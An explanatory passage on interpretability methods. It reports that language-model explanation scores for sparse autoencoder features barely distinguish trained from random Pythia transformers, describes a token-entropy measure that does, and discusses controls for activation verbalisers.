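Sparse autoencoders learn, without labels, to reconstruct activations from a few features at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will represent one concept, but they still have to judge whether the features mean anything. Because there are many thousands of features, researchers usually use a language model for this.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether such judgments would expose a network that had learned nothing. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, with 64 features for every activation and 32 features active at a time. They compared five versions of each model:

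- the trained model;
- the model at step 0, before any training;
- a copy with all weights random, but with the same mean and variance in each weight matrix as the trained model;
- a similar copy that kept the trained embeddings;
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector at every occurrence of a word.

For each of 100 features per autoencoder, Llama-3.1-70B read passages that activated the feature and wrote an explanation of it. It then received passages with some words marked and judged from the explanation whether those words had activated the feature. The score is an AUC.

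On the largest Pythia, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In smaller models, the trained version had a clearer advantage. The autoencoder's reconstruction metrics were also generally closer between the trained and random versions than between either and the control.

The control suggests that this happens because a word in the random models has the same embedding every time it occurs. Random layers preserve much of that embedding, so an autoencoder can find a feature for a single word, which is easy to explain. At layer 4 of the untrained 6.9-billion-weight model, one feature was active on the word *papers*. Llama described it as referring to written documents, but the passage that activated it most strongly was about abrasive papers. In the control, a word's embedding changes each time, so there is no consistent feature to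 find.

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated trained models from random ones. For each feature, they calculated how its total activation was divided among different tokens in the passages that activated it most, and took the entropy of these shares:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share that falls on token *i*. (The base of the logarithm only sets the unit.) A feature that is active only on *papers* has an entropy of zero, and one spread equally over eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. In trained models, entropy increased with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models, it tended to stay low.

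The control had high entropy at every layer, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of learning. Its features were active on many unrelated words, and Llama could not explain them. The trained model differed in that some of its features were both spread over many tokens and easy to explain. In the random models, features spread over more tokens generally had worse explanations.

The explanation score fails to detect not only an untrained network but also a poor autoencoder. When Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders with only two features per activation dimension and four active at a time, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations much less accurately, but their explanation scores hardly changed.

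As Heap and colleagues acknowledge, these results don't show that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. They cite an earlier study in which explanation scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and another in which autoencoders found much more structure in trained chess models than in random ones. They suggest that language differs from chess because many of its concepts are rare and tied to particular words, which makes them easy to find even after random layers. The later *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also focuses on comparisons with random baselines.

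### Language models that describe activations

Some newer methods replace the probe with a language model, called a verbaliser. Researchers feed it activations from the model under study and ask questions about them in ordinary language. Unlike an MLP probe, a verbaliser has billions of weights and can answer many questions before it receives any activations.

Suppose researchers give the model under study the sentence "She took a photo of the Eiffel Tower" and ask the verbaliser which country the activations relate to. The verbaliser might answer "France" because the model under study had linked the tower to France. But the verbaliser might instead recover only the words *Eiffel Tower* from the activations and supply the country from its own training, which is the worry Hewitt and Liang originally raised about probes.

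*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tests whether a verbaliser needs another model's activations to answer questions by giving it the original text instead. On some tasks, descriptions of the activations provided no information beyond what the verbaliser could get from the text, so good answers on those tasks are not evidence that the verbaliser revealed anything about the other model's internal workings.

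The study also pairs Llama 3, as the model under study, with Ministral as the verbaliser. If a question is about something specific to Llama, Ministral should do worse when it has only the text. The paper concludes that verbalising across models needs more work before it can show how much a description reveals about an unrelated model.

An untrained model would be another control. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem also applies to random weights, so a verbaliser trained on a random transformer's activations might recover enough of the input text to answer many questions correctly. If it did, correct answers about a trained model would be weak evidence that training had added the relevant information to its activations.

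A stricter test would use information that neither the text nor the verbaliser contains. For example, researchers could train the model under study on invented facts about invented people, then give it a sentence that mentions one of them only by name. A verbaliser given just the text could only guess where that person was born. If it answered correctly from the activations, the information must have come from the model under study, provided none of the people in the test had appeared in the verbaliser's training data.
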